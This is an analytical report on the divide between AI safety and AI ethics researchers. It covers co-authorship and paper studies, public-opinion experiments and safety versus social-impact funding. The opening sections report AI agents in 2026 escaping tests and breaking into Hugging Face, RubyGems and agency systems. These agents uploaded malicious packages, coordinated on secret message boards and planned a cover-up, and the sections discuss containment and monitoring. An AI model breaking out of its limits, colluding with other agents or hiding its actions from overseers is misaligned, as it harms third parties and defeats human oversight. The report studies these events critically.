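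Jones's argument was weaker when he listed loss of control among the predictions that had not come true. He published this on 8 October, more than two months after OpenAI had reported losing control of its agents. That loss was small and temporary compared with the one Coxon fears.

Franzen, one of the sceptics, thought that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight a hostile system with other AIs that were on their side. He worried more about people who use AI to kill and oppress. His first argument is hard to accept, because plenty of intelligent people have not valued other people's lives, and nobody has shown that machines are different. The second is more serious, but it depends on those AIs staying on people's side. The Hugging Face agents coordinated with one another, and people found out afterwards.

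Futrelle thought the summer's events were reason enough to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively", regardless of anyone's sincerity. He was writing in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine like *Jacobin*, so the dispute was now among people who already distrusted the companies. His cockroach comparison proved right about break-ins, since more of them did come to light. He relied on the researchers for the separate question of whether a series of break-ins makes extinction likely.

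A company's interests are still a good reason not to let it write the test its own model must pass, and to examine closely any rule it proposes. Critics have interests too. Merchant's newsletter depends on paying subscribers who dislike the technology industry, but that doesn't refute him either.

### Break-ins as a present harm

In most earlier disputes, social-impact researchers cited people whom existing programs had harmed, while long-term researchers made arguments about machines that did not exist. The agents of 2026 concerned both groups because they acted in ways their makers had not intended, which is the subject of technical safety research, and other people suffered the consequences.

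By mid-September OpenAI had acknowledged attacks on Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems. The RubyGems attack probably put the most people at risk, because programmers across the software industry use its code. Futrelle reports that, according to the researchers who uncovered the attack, the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login credentials. By the time of the council hearing, AI agents had also broken into the systems of several US federal agencies, according to Chen.

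This weakens the distraction argument's premise that present harms are certain and safety researchers' concerns are hypothetical. A powerful company had exposed RubyGems users to a risk they never agreed to, which is a complaint AI Now might have made in 2018. At Webster Hall, Khan attacked the industry with an example from safety research. Critics could still dismiss extinction, which was as unproven as before, but they could no longer dismiss loss of control.

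The two communities explained the cases differently. AI Now's Boyan Milanov blamed ordinary negligence in cybersecurity, where good practice is well understood. Companies should run untrusted software on a computer with no access to the internet, give it only the passwords its task requires, and monitor a log of what it does. An agent that reaches another firm's systems from inside a test has got past a barrier that should have been stronger. On this account, the company running the test is liable, whatever the agent's own tendencies.

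Safety researchers were more interested in the agents' character. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Futrelle quotes her fear that later swarms will cover their tracks better, so people may not get another warning as clear. Cotra was giving an impression, and she did not say how one would measure the distance to a takeover. But a weak barrier doesn't explain why more than a thousand agents worked together on an attack, or why they tried to hide it.

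The agents' secret message boards involve both kinds of failure. One is a security failure, because nobody should let a program under test set up its own communication channels. The other is the agents' plan for a cover-up, and a stronger barrier would not remove whatever led them to make it.

Both explanations can be true, and they call for different work. If negligence is most of the problem, companies can fix it now with methods that banks already use, and a regulator can fine those that don't. If training produces agents that look for ways around their limits, better barriers will help for a while, but each generation of more capable agents will test them harder. Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI took days to find out is consistent with either explanation.

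A record of attempted break-ins would help to distinguish weak security from faulty training. Suppose a company tightens its security and successful break-ins fall to zero. If its agents also stop trying to get out, the old barriers were the main fault. If they keep trying at the same rate and failing, the new barriers are working but the training is not. The public has so far had to rely on counts of successful break-ins, which would be zero in both cases.

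Such a record would also be useful to people who don't care about takeover. A hospital or welfare office about to give an agent access to its files would want to know how often that agent goes beyond its instructions. But the companies hold the logs. OpenAI brought in the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so they could study what the agents had written, but the public first heard about the German wiki and RubyGems from Reuters and outside researchers.

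## Measuring the divide: papers, co-authors, public attention and money

Most of the people who argued about extinction in New York were activists, politicians, executives or former employees of AI companies, so their quarrels are weak evidence of how divided ordinary researchers are. Several teams have tried to measure that divide by counting papers and co-authors, and others have tested the distraction argument on members of the public.

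### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

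A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by all the terms it matches. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. An author's score applies the same formula to all their papers together. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-authored a paper.

Of the co-author links, 83.1 percent connected two people on the same side, safety or ethics. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, only about half of the links would stay inside a group. Yet 51 percent of the people in the network were mixed, meaning they had published on both sides or combined the two subjects. Another 27 percent were pure safety authors, and 22 percent were pure ethics authors.

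These results seem to conflict, and the explanation is in the arithmetic. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent led to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. So for every link across the divide there were 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831.

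This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation can't have included a third group. It can't have left out the mixed authors either, because it would then have found no links across the divide. Any paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed. The calculation must therefore have put mixed authors on one side or the other. Someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers would presumably count as a safety researcher, and her work with other safety researchers would then count as evidence of separation.

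The method also creates some of the agreement it finds. Two people who publish only with each other always get the same label, whatever their interests. Roytburg and Miller compared their network to versions with the labels shuffled among authors, and the real one was clearly more divided. But shuffling doesn't keep these pairs' labels the same, so the comparison doesn't correct for the problem.

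Keywords are a crude way to sort papers. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which can appear in almost any paper on machine learning. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and human checkers agreed with more than 90 percent of its decisions. But the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper counted as safety or ethics. If a paper on privacy happened to include the word "validation", its authors would be classed as mixed, so the 51 percent is uncertain too.

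Other results suggest a smaller gap. A co-author counts as one step away, a co-author's co-author as two, and so on. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected slightly less often, at 15.0 percent. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

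Roytburg and Miller also warned that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics.

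### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used 3,555 papers to examine what researchers write about people they don't work with, which co-authorship doesn't show. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything the two main AI ethics conferences had published since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

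A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how much the paper discusses the other field's positions, and *integration* measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high sorts the papers into four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
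| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| **Compartmentalized coexistence** | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |

A confrontational paper might argue that people who fear losing control of AI greatly overestimate how well it works. A coexisting paper mentions fairness alongside safety without discussing what ethics researchers say about fairness. A bridging paper works on a problem that it treats as belonging to both fields. Of the papers, 95.4 percent were disengaged, and only 32 attacked the other field.

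Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. Someone measuring errors in a hospital program, for example, has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence. Many disengaged papers also mention the other field in passing. These make up about a third of all the safety papers and a fifth of the ethics papers.

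The few papers that go further differ by field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, while safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with it or to bridge the divide. This fits Olle Häggström's impression that demands for the other side to give up attention come mostly from ethics. The type of publication may explain part of the difference, since ethics conferences welcome essays that criticise a whole field and a safety laboratory's website mostly contains experiments.

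The fields share more subjects than this suggests. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how people might misuse AI, and distributional shift. When the data change, ethics researchers ask whether a system becomes less fair, while safety researchers ask whether it stops working.

The two groups of researchers engage with each other most often over how to give an AI system values. Learning a reward from human preferences, a standard safety method, was a subject of 25 percent of the bridging papers and 38 percent of the confrontational ones, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers. In a bridging paper, researchers might use the method to ask whose values a chatbot should have, while in a confrontational one they might argue that people's conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target. A fifth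 of the disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers did.

That is a missed opportunity, because safeguards can work against each other. Researchers have found that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of such conflicts and of who bears the harm. They also found that, in both fields, about three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group dealt with what a safety test can prove. Auditors and alignment researchers could work on that question together even if they disagree about extinction.

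The scores themselves are less certain than the table makes them look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared the results with the model's, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The human raters then read the model's reasons wherever it disagreed with them, and changed their own score if they were persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised human scores were no longer independent of the model.

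This uncertainty barely affects the 95 percent figure, but it could substantially change the count of 32 attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the roughly 3,400 it had classed as disengaged. If the model was wrong about one in a hundred of the disengaged papers, 34 more papers would belong in the rare modes, which is more than all the attacks it found. The collection also leaves out social media and the online forums where safety researchers often publish, which is where much of the quarrelling happens.

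### What counts as safety

For *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro had language models classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety research rose from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. By then it had overtaken ethics, which had 1,213 papers, or 6.0 percent.

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020, although the distraction argument might lead someone to expect a decline. The ethics share of all papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. Conferences do not have a fixed number of places, and these ten accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. At the general conferences on machine learning and language, however, where most AI researchers publish, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

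The growth in safety research at these conferences was in technical rather than long-term work, and very little of it was about catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), deliberate attacks on models to find weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling AI that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. However, the count leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety laboratories publish a lot of their work.

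Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned it, 6 of them only as a dataset label, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that a field which claims to protect everyone has left Black people out of its idea of catastrophe.

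Their definitions put research on social bias in language models under ethics, unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that this makes the finding that research on race counts as ethics "partly true by construction". They offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels, but the count of 8 isn't really one of them, because the definition determines which papers are in the group of 2,182.

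Silva and Oduro's evidence on where papers appear is more convincing. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the 254 papers that focused on race, but only 2.5 percent of all the papers. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts described racial harm as a safety issue. Even papers about harm from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that harm speakers of African American English, presented it as an ethics issue. A safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss research on its own filters. However, their models were given only abstracts, so the count excludes papers that discuss race only in the main text.

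*Whose Safety?* also casts doubt on the network of co-authors. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. They agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of their safety labels. Most of the remaining safety-labelled papers were about the reliability of ordinary systems, or used words like "conservative" and "robust" in a sense unrelated to safety. The figure of 83.1 percent therefore measures the distance between ethics and a wide range of technical research, much of it by people who may have no opinion about advanced AI.

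### Whether headlines about extinction reduce other worries

None of these studies can show whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that, for each supposed effect of the warnings, it is a separate question whether it has happened, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it draws anything away from present harms. A randomised experiment can test whether the warnings cause an effect, at least on public opinion.

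Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each person in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording would not affect the answers.

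Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two questions, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. The rise was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

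One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which had more participants. The paper's title says that the narratives "do not distract", but its text says, more accurately, that there is no consistent evidence that they do. Hoes is also cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

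Rating scales also can't show trade-offs. A participant can raise extinction from 5 to 7 and leave bias at 8 because there is no fixed total of points to divide, whereas a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

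Reading five headlines in one sitting doesn't closely replicate months of news coverage. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking participants to divide 100 points, or an imaginary budget, among AI's risks, or by counting the hours that legislative committees spend on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning.

Some campaigners think extinction is a less effective message than present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. In the study, published ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, they concluded that talk of extinction had not led to sustained public action. They work in campaigning and policy organisations, so they know the practical problem but also want a message that wins support.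 If they are right, people who want stricter rules for advanced AI have a reason to talk more about present harms rather than distract from them.

### What researchers and the public put first

Even without seeing any headlines, participants in the third of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one takes the question literally, since extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Perhaps people find it hard to rate something so large on a ten-point scale, or treat an unlikely event as less serious.

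The Blue Rose poll of September 2026 found most Americans worried about both extinction and job losses, but it did not ask them to choose between the two. The earlier experiments do not show how people felt after that summer's break-ins.

AI researchers don't divide neatly into the two camps either. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any development, and 71 percent said the same of worsening economic inequality. About 70 percent also wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Only around 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

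For an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center asked the public and experts who work on AI the same questions. In both groups, 55 percent were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions. But 56 percent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with only 25 percent of the experts.

### Money for safety

Funding is the most direct test of whether one agenda has grown at the other's expense. The best figures come from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit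 more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The three yearly figures are comparable because they cover the same kinds of work.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers the other donors too. Its estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because they include some money twice, as when Coefficient gives to an organisation that makes its own grants, and because several of the 2026 figures are plans. The second-largest 2026 figure is $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

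Not all of this money is for alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological and computer security and the effects of AI on young people. Social-impact researchers could seek funding for work on the last of these, but the foundation does not take applications. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund now has a "fairness" section, which accounts for about $8 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main round this year.

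### Money for social impact

The closest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says the money will support work on labour, democracy, education, security and the arts over five years. The members range from supporters of the humanities to foundations that fight inequality, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. A good part of the $500 million will therefore go to things other than research.

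According to *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (Cummings, 2026), the coalition's first grants, announced in May, totalled $18 million and included $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for a civic education programme. AI Now and DAIR were among the nine, according to *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (Causeartist, 2026). The same year, Coefficient promised more than $70 million over two years to one technical safety group, Redwood Research. AI Now and DAIR have other donors, but none is known to give on that scale.

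The table compares the main figures from donors, governments and companies.

| | Safety | Social impact | How far they can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundations and other donors** | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | $500 million over five years | Poorly: most large safety donors against one coalition |
| **Governments** | More than £27 million for Britain's Alignment Project | £31 million for Responsible AI UK, announced in 2023 | Roughly: both British, but the first includes company money |
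| **Companies** | Computing worth $250 million over five years from Nvidia | No similar total | Not at all |

Divided evenly across years, Humanity AI's money comes to $100 million a year, about a nineteenth of what the safety donors expected to give in 2026. The real gap is smaller, because Ford, MacArthur and others also fund social-impact work outside the coalition. Nobody has added up those grants as Manifund has for safety, but even if they came to several times as much as Humanity AI's, safety would still be well ahead. In 2017, by contrast, one fund for AI ethics was more than twice as large as Elon Musk's gift for safety.

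Public money looks more balanced, at least in Britain. The Alignment Project, run by the AI Security Institute, began with £15 million in 2025. Anthropic was among its first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Responsible AI UK, which the national research funding agency supports, studies the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and policing. In the United States, two government science agencies jointly fund research on interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million each. Universities also pay many social-impact researchers from their ordinary budgets, and grant counts exclude those salaries.

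Company spending is the largest unknown. Nvidia's $250 million is the stated value of access to computing power, not cash. AI developers employ many safety researchers and some economists, but don't publish what they spend on either. Including that spending would probably widen safety's lead, because companies need alignment research, but not studies of their own market power, to make their products usable.

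### Whether one has grown at the other's expense

The rise in safety funding seems to have come mostly from people who already cared about safety. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had been in the field for a long time and were giving much more. None of Humanity AI's ten foundations appears among the safety funders in the November edition. Victoria Krakovna described this pattern in 2018, when she compared the two budgets to separate growing pies.

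Coefficient Giving's increase in AI safety funding in 2025 appears not to have required cuts to its other causes, such as global health. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says its total giving rose by more than 50 percent that year, and Manifund puts the new total at over $1 billion. That implies a rise of roughly $330 million, of which AI safety accounted for $183 million, so funding for other causes could grow too. Avoiding cuts could be harder in 2026, when Coefficient plans to give as much to AI safety alone as it gave to all causes in 2025.

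Social-impact funding also grew after the warnings of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and Humanity AI's pledge is more than twice that. It is unclear from these totals whether talk of extinction reduced this funding or increased it by helping persuade foundations that AI mattered.

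An institution that dropped one agenda as it took up the other would be better evidence of displacement. The foundations' published figures show no such case, but the British government comes close. Its AI institute dropped bias as a focus in February 2025 and opened the Alignment Project five months later. Ministers did not say that money had moved from one to the other, but the two agendas would compete for the institute's limited number of researchers.
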